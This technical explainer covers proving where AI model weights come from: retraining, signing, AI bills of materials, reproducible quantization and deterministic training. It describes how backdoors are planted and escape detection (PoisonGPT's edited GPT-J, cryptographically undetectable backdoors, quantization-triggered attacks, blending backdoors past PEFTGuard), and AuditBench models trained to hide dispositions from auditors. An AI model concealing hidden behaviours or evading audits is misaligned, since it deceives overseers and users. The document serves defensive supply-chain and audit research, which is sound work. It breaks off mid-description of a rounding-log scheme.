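# Binding model weights to their training data and code: retraining, attestation and their limits

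## Why a released model cannot be checked against its data and code

Binding an AI model's weights to its training data and code means producing evidence that those weights came from running that code on that data. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Many developers publish the weights, and some also publish the data and code, but a person who downloads all three usually has no practical way to confirm that the weights came from that data and code. This matters to anyone who relies on a claim about a model's origin, such as a company checking a model for tampering before installing it, or a regulator reviewing a declaration about copyrighted data. The Prover is the party that trained the model and makes a claim about how it did so. The Verifier is the party that checks the claim, such as a user, an auditor, a regulator or another state.

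### The claim and its parts

Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the model on a batch of examples from the training data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. For a large model, it repeats this many thousands of times. The training code consists of this program and the scripts that clean and order the data. It uses random numbers to set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and computes them from one initial number, the random seed, so the same seed always yields the same sequence. From time to time the program saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, usually so that training can resume after a crash.

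In cryptography, a hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice find a second file with the same hash. A signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed the file and that it has not changed since.

With these terms, the claim that a Verifier would like to check is

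*W = Train(D, C, M, s, h)*

where *W* stands for the published weights, *D* for the data, *C* for the code, *M* for the settings (for example, how far the weights may move at each step) and *s* for the seed. The last term, *h*, is hardware noise: small differences in arithmetic that arise because a graphics processor does many sums in parallel and not always in the same order. When training continues from an existing model, the weights of that model belong to *M*. A Prover can hand over *D*, *C*, *M* and *s* as files. Nobody chooses *h*, and training software normally keeps no record of it.

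Releases differ in how much of the right-hand side an outsider can see. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes "open weights" from "Open Source AI" as follows.

| What the developer releases | Open weights | Open Source AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes |
| Training data | No | Where the law allows |
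| Description of the data's composition | In part or not at all | In full |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Optional |

If a developer releases only the weights, a Verifier has *W* and whatever the developer chose to write about it. A fuller release adds *C* and, where the law allows, *D*. The Open Source Initiative says such openness enables "complete reproducibility", which is true in the sense that other people can repeat the training procedure, though they may not get the same *W*.

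### PoisonGPT

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) demonstrated this gap with GPT-J-6B, an openly published language model from the research group EleutherAI. Huynh and Hardouin used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an existing technique that rewrites a single factual association in finished weights, to make the model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model answered other questions as before, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real name. Hugging Face disabled the repository after they made the experiment public.

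One benchmark is weak evidence that an edit would escape notice. ToxiGen has little to do with history, so a similar score is unsurprising, and a single question about the moon landing would have exposed the change. But a tester has to think of that question, and an attacker needs to change only one fact that the tester doesn't check. Huynh and Hardouin's employer, the start-up Mithril Security, was preparing a tool for certifying where models come from and so had an interest in the result, but the steps are public and anyone can repeat them.

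The demonstration combined two problems with different remedies. The first is impersonation. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload under the group's name, so the trick depended on users overlooking a missing letter, and Huynh and Hardouin regarded it as easy to defend against. The second is that nothing in a file of weights shows how the model was made. If an insider at EleutherAI had edited the model before its first release, the name would have been right and any signature valid. A user suspicious of the demonstration's impersonation could at least have compared the file's hash with that of the genuine GPT-J-6B, but a model released for the first time has no genuine copy to compare with.

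### Alice and Bob

Huynh and Hardouin, in *Open Source Is Crucial for AI Transparency but Needs More Tooling*, explain this second problem with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice has trained a model and tells Bob that it came from a certain dataset and program. She gives him the weights, data and code, and Bob runs the code on the data. If he gets exactly Alice's weights, her claim stands, because there are so many possible sets of weights that different data or code would not produce the same one by accident. (Someone can sometimes deliberately construct two datasets that give the same result, which is a separate weakness.) Bob can then read the data and code, and whatever confidence he gains in them carries over to the model.

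If Bob retrains the model, his weights will normally differ from Alice's. Hardware noise alone can cause this, even if she gives him her seed. He can learn little from a mismatch, since he would expect one whether or not Alice was honest. For a large model, the cost of a second run usually keeps him from trying at all. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that claims about a model's origin are "non-falsifiable". A developer who kept copyrighted or personal data out of the training set cannot prove it, and someone who releases a backdoored model can attribute it to reputable sources with little risk of being refuted.

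That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Bob would have reason to be suspicious if his model turned out far weaker than Alice's, and engineers can suppress hardware noise if they plan for it. But as long as the noise remains, Bob has to accept weights that are merely close to hers, and a deliberate edit as small as the one in PoisonGPT may fall within the margin he allows.

Written documentation does not fill the gap. Laws such as the EU AI Act ask developers for details of training but rely on the developers' word for them, as Aguirre and Millet (2024) observe in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, a joint project of Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. A developer could present a false or partial training set, and nobody could show that it had. Even without malice, competitive pressure and the experimental nature of the work give developers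 reasons to under-report how much training went into a model, or how many unplanned changes they made to get it working.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Software has a version of this problem. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into a binary file, which people mostly cannot. A user who installs the binary has to trust that it came from the published source. The established remedy is the reproducible build. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result. The Open Source Security Foundation's glossary entry *Reproducible Build* describes the benefit as an independently verifiable path from source to binary. Several outsiders rebuild the program, agree on the correct result, and treat any deviation as suspect. The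 Apache Software Foundation requires reproducible builds for its projects that build and sign their releases on automated servers. Two builds on independently managed machines must match, which makes it less likely that an intruder on one of them inserted malicious code.

Bob's experiment applies the same check to training. The check works for software because engineers first removed the harmless causes of variation, such as differing compiler versions, so that a mismatch became a warning sign. It is also practical because rebuilding a program takes little computation compared with training a large model. Most training runs meet neither condition. Aguirre and Millet apply this point to the AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which is based on a similar document for software and lists the data, code and other components from which a model was made. Because a Verifier cannot validate an AIBOM by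 retraining the model, they argue that a trusted system or third party has to record and certify each step during training.

### Why inspecting the weights is no substitute

A Verifier might examine the model itself instead of its training history. This cannot answer some questions, because the weights carry no plain record of how much computing power was used to train them or which licences covered the data. It is more promising for checking safety, particularly for finding backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until the input contains a certain trigger, and it is the kind of tampering that a buyer most wants to rule out.

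Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a search for backdoors must fail for some models. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm returns an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits of any application so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. The strength of the result depends on what the bank is allowed to inspect.

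If the bank can only submit inputs and read outputs, the firm can backdoor any model. It adds a component that changes the output when the input contains a valid digital signature and otherwise lets the original model answer. Finding even one input on which the two models differ would amount to forging a signature, so the backdoor is as hard to detect as the signature is to forge. A bank that can read the model's internals, however, might notice the added component.

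When the bank receives the complete weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly drawn functions and then learns how to combine the results. The other is a network with a single hidden layer. Undetectability depends on the assumed difficulty of lattice problems in the first case and of finding a planted pattern in random data in the second. Cryptographers take these assumptions seriously, but they are unproven. The result matters for binding because the firm uses the prescribed data, follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. In the notation above, its statements about *D*, *C* and *M* are all true and the fault lies in *s*.

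Evidence about data and code is therefore incomplete without evidence about the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues name some ways to provide it: the Verifier supplies the random numbers, the Prover proves that it drew them properly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, generates them jointly. They add that this helps only a customer who specifies the training procedure and buys computing power, not one who also relies on the firm's expertise to design the procedure.

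None of this shows that current language models contain such backdoors. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to arbitrary training methods, but only if an obfuscation step follows training, and under stronger cryptographic assumptions. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to use but infeasible for a defender to reconstruct. A defender with as many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure that taught it to the model. The proof does not cover attacks on the training randomness, which Goldwasser and colleagues used. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger at work, which someone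 who has just downloaded a model does not.

Two further results explain why a general-purpose backdoor detector is unlikely. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that a detector which assumes nothing about the attacker cannot work unless the set of possible data values is very small. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally. Detectors that do make assumptions remain possible, and some work well within their limits.

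From 2020 onwards, TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, paid competing teams to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two methods that emerged. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to a trigger that would set off the bad behaviour, did better but needed much more computation. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from poisoned models without error. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly random guessing. That is a small sample, but an attacker may well accept a trigger that sometimes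 fails. The teams also found clean models with accidental weaknesses that looked like backdoors, as the theory would suggest. The programme did not cover models above seven billion parameters, which leaves out most of the systems that a regulator would worry about.

The newer scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It prompts the model to leak fragments of those examples, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how strongly they capture the model's attention and narrow its output. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, and Microsoft reports few false alarms on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. When tested on six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code, where the output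 varies, it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of them, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft warns against treating the scanner as a complete solution.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried that scanner on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak signs of memorisation. They instead train a second, publicly available model to match the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ point towards the hidden behaviour. For several kinds of backdoor, the method ranked prompts that pointed towards the hidden behaviour at the top far more often than chance. However, it assumes that the second model is clean, so the Verifier has to trust that model's origin.

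Attackers also adapt to detectors. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes PEFTGuard, which detects backdoors in adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model), and a later attack that made PEFTGuard ineffective by blending the backdoor into the other weights.

Hidden behaviour need not have a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 undesirable dispositions, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An automated auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which only varied the prompts. Tools that read the model's internals did less well. The auditor ran on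 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger one might do better. Even so, the auditor knew that each model had a planted fault. A Verifier with an unfamiliar model does not know whether there is a fault to find, and cannot take an unsuccessful search as proof that there is none.

### Ways of establishing the link

The alternative is to obtain evidence about the training run. Signing the weights is the simplest step, but it shows only who vouched for the file. A Verifier can retrain the whole model if the Prover has suppressed the hardware noise and somebody pays for the second run. To reduce the expense, the Prover can hand over the checkpoints so that the Verifier repeats only some of the segments, the stretches of training between consecutive checkpoints. Training can also run on hardware that records which software it loaded and issues a signed statement about it, called an attestation.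 Finally, a zero-knowledge proof of training proves mathematically that the weights came from a stated computation, without revealing the data or the weights.

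## What a signature on the weights proves

A signature on the weights does not show how the Prover trained the model. Even if the Prover also signs hashes of the data and code, this does not bind the weights to them, because the Verifier still has to take the Prover's word that those files were the ones used.

### From hashing to checking

The most widely supported format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in June 2025. A free program called model-signing implements it. OpenSSF released version 1.0 in April 2025, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, from October 2025, was still the latest version in May 2026. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

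1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads).
2. It lists the name and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the developer uses a service called Sigstore, the program also records the signature in a public log.
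5. After downloading the model, a user runs the program again. It checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that developers can sign with keys they already own or with Sigstore. A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it, and Sigstore avoids this risk by not using long-lived keys. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's login service, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, a public record of signing events, and proof of the entry accompanies the model so that users can check the signature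 after the certificate expires.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. Anyone at the company who watches the log for unexpected entries can see the insider's signature, but the log cannot stop the insider from signing.

A signature does not show what happened to the weights before signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing just before publication, which leaves the weights unprotected by a signature until then. Google (2025), which helped develop model-signing, notes that the guarantee depends on trustworthy training infrastructure. HiddenLayer, a security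 company that also worked on model-signing, cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious code carried a valid signature.

### Impersonation, cost and adoption

Signing addresses the impersonation part of PoisonGPT, provided the user knows whose signature to expect. If the user tells the program to expect EleutherAI's signature, a model signed by anyone else fails the check. But the owner of a lookalike account can also sign models under the lookalike name, so a website that displays only a "signed" badge would give one to both accounts.

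OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype automatically signed each upload with the uploader's account identity, and access controls determined who could sign for an organisation. This makes the displayed name reliable.

A signature also protects users if someone breaks into the hosting site, since altered files no longer match the manifest. Signing takes little compute, because the program only has to read each file once to hash it. However, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds the process slow for models above a terabyte, mainly because developers have to hash and sign again after every change. The paper's method runs the hashing on graphics processors instead. For a finished release, hashing and signing take negligible compute compared with training.

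NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of its examples is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained, so a signer does not necessarily know how the model was trained. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to check its Granite models. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, the user enters an IBM email address as the expected identity. From Granite 5.0, the user compares certificate fingerprints with those on IBM's website. IBM still calls signing an experimental feature.

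Fewer users may check signatures than these releases suggest. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that enforcing signature checks during download is still manual. Red Hat ships an add-on that checks a model before the server starts, but only for workloads an administrator has labelled. Experience with other software suggests that a free tool alone will not make signing universal. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that mandates increased the number of signatures and that dedicated tools improved their quality.

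### Adding hashes of the data and code

Software engineers also sign records of how they built a program, often using in-toto, a format for signed statements about each step in a process. These statements can list the hashes of the input and output files. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework uses this format. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the service that built the program and lists the instructions, parameters, environment variables and hashes of the components. A similar record for training would identify the training service and list the hashes of the data and code.

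OMS already uses the in-toto format for its manifest, but Maruseac and colleagues list information about training data among future features. A developer can put a dataset in the signed folder today. The signature then shows that one party vouched for both the dataset and the weights, but not that training on the dataset produced the weights.

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, collects more of this information. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas it covers: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Programs can read an AIBOM directly, whereas the model cards developers write for Hugging Face are mostly prose. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends recording a hash of each dataset version, along with the preprocessing and sampling, but not the data itself.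 A developer can then commit to a private dataset without revealing it, and cannot later substitute another without changing the hash. But an outsider who never receives the data learns nothing about its contents from the hash.

*TAIBOM* (2025) proposes a format with added attestations and describes the trust guarantees of existing formats as limited and often unverifiable. An AIBOM's reliability depends largely on who writes it. The ALOHA tool, for example, generates one from information the developer has published on Hugging Face, so any false statement there carries over into the AIBOM.

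*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype training platform that takes this task away from the developer. A neutral party would run the platform. The developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings, but cannot run any other code. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs itself, and signs the AIBOM with its own key. In tests on a single machine with a consumer graphics card, producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

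A developer acting alone could enter a false data hash on such a platform only if it found a security flaw. The Verifier has to trust the operator instead, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back the operator. The restriction on code is a serious limitation because the prototype accepts only approved classification and regression jobs in one software framework, TensorFlow, while developers of large language models usually write their own training code. The platform also accepts poisoned data if its format is valid, because it records which data the developer submitted but does not check its quality.

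### A false manifest that passes every check

Without a neutral platform, a dishonest Prover can sign whatever it likes. Suppose that it trains a model on a collection of licensed books and a second collection of pirated ones, and wants to hide the second. It publishes the weights, the training code and the licensed collection, and signs a manifest with three entries. (The hashes here are invented and shortened.)

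| File | Description in the manifest | Hash in the manifest | Hash the Verifier computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | Weights | 9f2c… | 9f2c… |
| train.py | Training code | 41ab… | 41ab… |
| licensed-books.tar | All training data | 7d03… | 7d03… |

The signature is valid, the public log contains it, and all three hashes match. But the description "all training data" is false, and none of the checks tests it. In the notation of the previous section, the Verifier has confirmed that it holds the files the Prover calls *W*, *D* and *C*, but not that *W = Train(D, C, M, s, h)*. The checks would also pass if the Prover had listed a dataset it never used.

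The Coalition for Secure AI openly acknowledges this. It recommends the "claimant model", in which a user decides whom to trust, checks that this party made the claim, and then believes it. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts that party less in future. This works reasonably well when lies are usually discovered, but a false statement about training data may stay hidden for years. It might surface only through a former employee, a court order, or a model that reproduces a book supposedly absent from its training data.

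If the lie surfaces, the signature gives a court or regulator good evidence of who claimed what. The Prover can hardly deny having made the statement or say that it referred to a different model, as it could with an unsigned web page that it can edit. A developer who signs a false statement therefore makes the case against itself easier to prove, so the Coalition for Secure AI's claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is hard to accept.

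### Proposals to enforce and link signed claims

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that examines a model before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The Prover supplies signed claims about training, covering the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs. It also supplies claims about the release, such as the file format, any embedded code, security scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate checks the format and any signatures, scans the files for malicious code, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. If a company already monitors how running programs behave, the gate can use those results too.

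In one worked example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a file format that can execute code when someone opens it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, so that staff can ask for a signature or convert the file to a safer format.

Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no results. They intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure delays, false alarms and coverage, which they define as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. That definition is generous because it counts a step even if the rule fires for an unrelated reason, such as a missing signature.

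The signatures and hashes in the false manifest above would also pass the gate. Tan and colleagues call the claims verifiable because a user can confirm that they belong to the exact file downloaded. Users can indeed confirm this, and it is useful, but it does not test whether the claims are true. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans cannot fully detect subtle backdoors, and they do not claim that the gate would withstand attackers who adapt to it.

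In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records. The first covers the training data. The provider hashes each document, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes the results, repeating this until a single hash remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the provider prove that a given document belongs to the recorded collection without revealing the others. The second record contains the hash of the weights and refers to the first. Further records cover any quantization and the deployment, and the system signs each output it gives a user. An auditor can start from one output and follow the references back to the training data.

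Each reference shows that the provider linked two records, but nobody recomputes the training that is supposed to connect them. The Merkle tree can prove that a document is in the recorded collection, but not that the provider trained only on that collection. The provider also fills in the field of the data record that states whether all the data was licensed. Sharif warns that a thief with the provider's root key could forge the whole chain. A dishonest provider could do the same, since it already holds the key.

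Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Individuals can submit such drafts, and submission does not make a draft a standard or imply that the IETF endorses it. The version dated 31 March 2026 expired on 2 October 2026.

### Converted, quantized and merged files

People often run a processed copy of a model instead of the file the developer signed. Conversion changes the file format. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. Merging combines the weights of several models. All three normally change the file's bytes and therefore its hash, so the original signature no longer matches. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) repeated one conversion with a newer version of the same tool and got identical weights, but the hash changed because the descriptive information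 in the file was different.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a new signature for each derived file. That signature identifies whoever made the file but does not link the file to the original. A dishonest person could add a backdoor during quantization and sign the result. The Verifier has to quantize the original weights again and compare the hashes to rule this out. This takes far less compute than repeating the training, but it requires a detailed record of how the derived file was made.

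Liu and Tsai looked for such records in August 2026. Of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal computers, 198 had suitable files. For 148 of these, the original weights and any calibration file appeared to be available. Only 19 named the version of the quantization program, and none recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, so none of the 198 met their standard. This is partly because the format has no field for that information, and the files may still be reproducible.

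To find out what was missing, they tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories. The information on the model pages was enough to reproduce one. They then added the number format used for each tensor (a block of weights), which the person who made the file had partly chosen by hand, and whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single operations. Merging them changes the rounding slightly, which can change the scale the program selects for a group of weights and therefore the bytes it stores. With both facts, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on an x86 processor and five on an Arm processor. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the program, which adapted itself to the processor it was compiled on.

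Quantization may also use a calibration file, which records how important different weights were when the model processed some sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed such a file from the same text and got slightly different values. Quantizing with the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The Verifier cannot reliably recreate the calibration file, so the file must accompany the model.

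A derived file needs a record along these lines:

| Operation | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Conversion | Hash of the source weights; tool, version and options |
| Quantization | Hash of the source weights; number format of each tensor; calibration file and its hash; program version, compiler settings and processor type; tokenizer and other non-weight parts |
| Merging | Hash of each source model; method and proportions; tool and version |

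Sharif's draft would record the quantization tool's hash and the error that quantization introduced in each layer, so that a Verifier could reject unusually large errors. A hash identifies a tool but is not enough to rebuild it on another machine. The error limits are also a weak defence against deliberate changes. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from the harmless variation between honest builds, and that a targeted edit evaded their statistical test altogether. Requiring an exact match avoids both problems.

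Even an exact match offers no protection if the original weights are malicious. An attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for this attack. Quantizing this model correctly produces the harmful file, and a Verifier who repeats the quantization gets the same result.

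## Repeating a training run exactly

A Verifier with a detailed enough record can quantize a model again and get the same file bit for bit. Training is harder to repeat because it involves far more arithmetic, spread over many processors. Several groups have repeated stretches of training bit for bit, although Huynh and Hardouin had earlier called exact reproduction "quasi-impossible". Making training repeatable slows it by widely varying amounts, and the slowdown tends to be largest when the results must match on different types of hardware.

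### Why the order of additions matters

Computers do most training arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2 to the power of 24), but just above that only every second one. The computer rounds anything in between. The result of adding 1 twice therefore depends on the grouping:

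- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216. The number 16,777,217 has no exact representation and lies halfway between two numbers that do. The standard rule for ties sends it back down to 16,777,216, and the second addition goes the same way.
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218. The two small numbers first make 2, which is large enough to survive.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, and each weight adjustment adds up contributions from all the examples in a batch. Changing the order of these additions can change the last digits of the result, even if nobody has made a mistake.

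### What changes the order

A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads that run in parallel, then combines their partial sums. In some kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU), each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and can differ between two runs on the same machine. *DASH* (2026) measured the effect for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word to the others. Ten identical calculations of the weight adjustments differed by roughly 0.0001 with ordinary kernels and not at all with deterministic kernels, which always add in the same order.

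Software libraries usually contain several kernels for the same operation and choose one based on the size of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes a quick speed test. This choice can be hard to notice. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that when a language model processed the same text twice on one NVIDIA GH200, the results matched at only 30% of positions. The deterministic mode in PyTorch, a machine-learning framework, did not help. The cause was an attention kernel in version 9.24 of NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and reruns became identical once the researchers disabled it. The test did not involve training, but training relies on the same libraries. Updating a library can also change the results, since the new version may contain different kernels or choose between them differently.

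The number of GPUs affects whether a run repeats exactly, because developers divide the batch and the matrices among the GPUs, and each GPU then contributes a partial sum. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the language model Qwen3-8B's predictions changed when it ran on four GPUs instead of two, before training had begun. With numbers stored in 4 bits, 18 times as many predictions changed as with a common 16-bit format. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave identical results in both formats. Developers are moving to smaller number formats to save money, so this source of variation is likely to grow.

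Finally, types of GPU differ in their number of computing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide the same work differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) adds two causes unrelated to order. One is merging multiplications and additions into single operations, which can also change a quantized file. The other is that Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

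### How small differences grow

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in one step carries into the next. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces an example from a ByteDance training run on about a thousand GPUs. A faulty kernel corrupted a few rows of weights on one GPU at around step 3,080. At the next step the loss, which measures the model's error, differed from that of a correct run by about 0.00001. By the time the two loss curves had visibly separated, most of the GPUs held wrong values. The cause in this case was a bug, but rounding differences spread through the weights in the same way.

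The resulting models are similar but not interchangeable. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared pairs of models trained on different GPU types with pairs trained on differently ordered data. By a standard measure of distance, the weights differed by 1.1 when the GPU type changed and by 133.2 when the data order changed. Hardware noise thus had a much smaller effect than data order, which most developers consider arbitrary. Even so, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites evidence that a retrained model can get individual examples wrong that the original model got right.

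Even differences this small change the hash, so a Verifier who wants an exact match has to remove the noise altogether.

### What a random seed controls

A fixed seed is meant to determine the starting weights, the order of the examples, and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network at each step. It does not affect the order in which a GPU adds numbers. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its training software, therefore treats seeded runs and bitwise-deterministic runs as separate goals and describes the first as adding little overhead.

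Even the choices that a seed governs can differ between machines, because different types of hardware may generate different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues generated random numbers on five types of NVIDIA GPU using the same seed. The results were identical on all five for requests of up to 40,960 numbers at a time. At 40,961 the oldest type produced different numbers, and at 69,633 a second type did too. The order of the examples can also change with the number of GPUs, because ordinary data-loading programs distribute the examples differently.

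| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What else the Prover can do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and dropout | Usually, on the same hardware and software | Compute each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
| Order of the examples | Usually, with the same number of GPUs | Define one order for the whole run, then divide it among the GPUs |
| Order of additions within a GPU | No | Use deterministic kernels |
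| Order of additions between GPUs | No | Combine the partial sums in a fixed order |
| Differences between GPU types | No | Log the rounding, fix every operation, or make the sums exact |

A Verifier who starts from a checkpoint needs more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else a training program carries from one step to the next: the running averages it uses to scale each adjustment, its place in the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments, the step counters, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. If any of these is missing, the repeated run can depart from the original even if the starting weights look right.

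### Deterministic kernels on identical hardware

The simplest way to repeat a run exactly is to use the same type and number of GPUs, the same software versions and only deterministic kernels. Rhyner and colleagues collected the slowdowns reported in earlier work. The slowdown was 2% for Megatron Core, a library for training large models. It was less than 1% on one type of GPU for EasyScale, a system that keeps results the same when the number of GPUs changes. Making EasyScale's results match across GPU types raised the slowdown to 236% for image-recognition models.

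Large developers have their own reasons to want determinism. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese language model, describes deterministic kernels for every stage from initial training to use, with "minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek values them for debugging because engineers can repeat a step where training suddenly went wrong and find the cause. The same kernels could also help an auditor repeat the training.

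Zhou and colleagues are less optimistic. They consider making all the software deterministic too costly for production at ByteDance, and perhaps infeasible. Their own tool fixes the sources of variation that are easy to control, such as seeds, data order and kernel choice, and treats any remaining mismatch as a possible bug. With these controls, they matched more runs than they expected, including some from different training frameworks. They may disagree with DeepSeek partly because DeepSeek developed kernels for its own model, while ByteDance uses several frameworks.

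This remedy works for a Verifier who can rent the same machines, but not for an auditor with a few GPUs who wants to check a run that used thousands, or for anyone returning to a model after its hardware has been retired.

### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to match results across GPU types. The Prover keeps a log of how it rounded, and the Verifier follows the log:

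1. The Prover calculates in 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer of the network to 32 bits. Hardware noise affects only the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually removes it.
2. Occasionally a result falls almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. One GPU may then round it up and another down, and from that point the two runs drift apart.
3. For results near the halfway point, the Prover logs whether it rounded up or down. For all others it logs "ignore".
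4. The Verifier repeats the training on a different GPU. If its own rounding disagrees with a logged direction, it switches to the Prover's choice.

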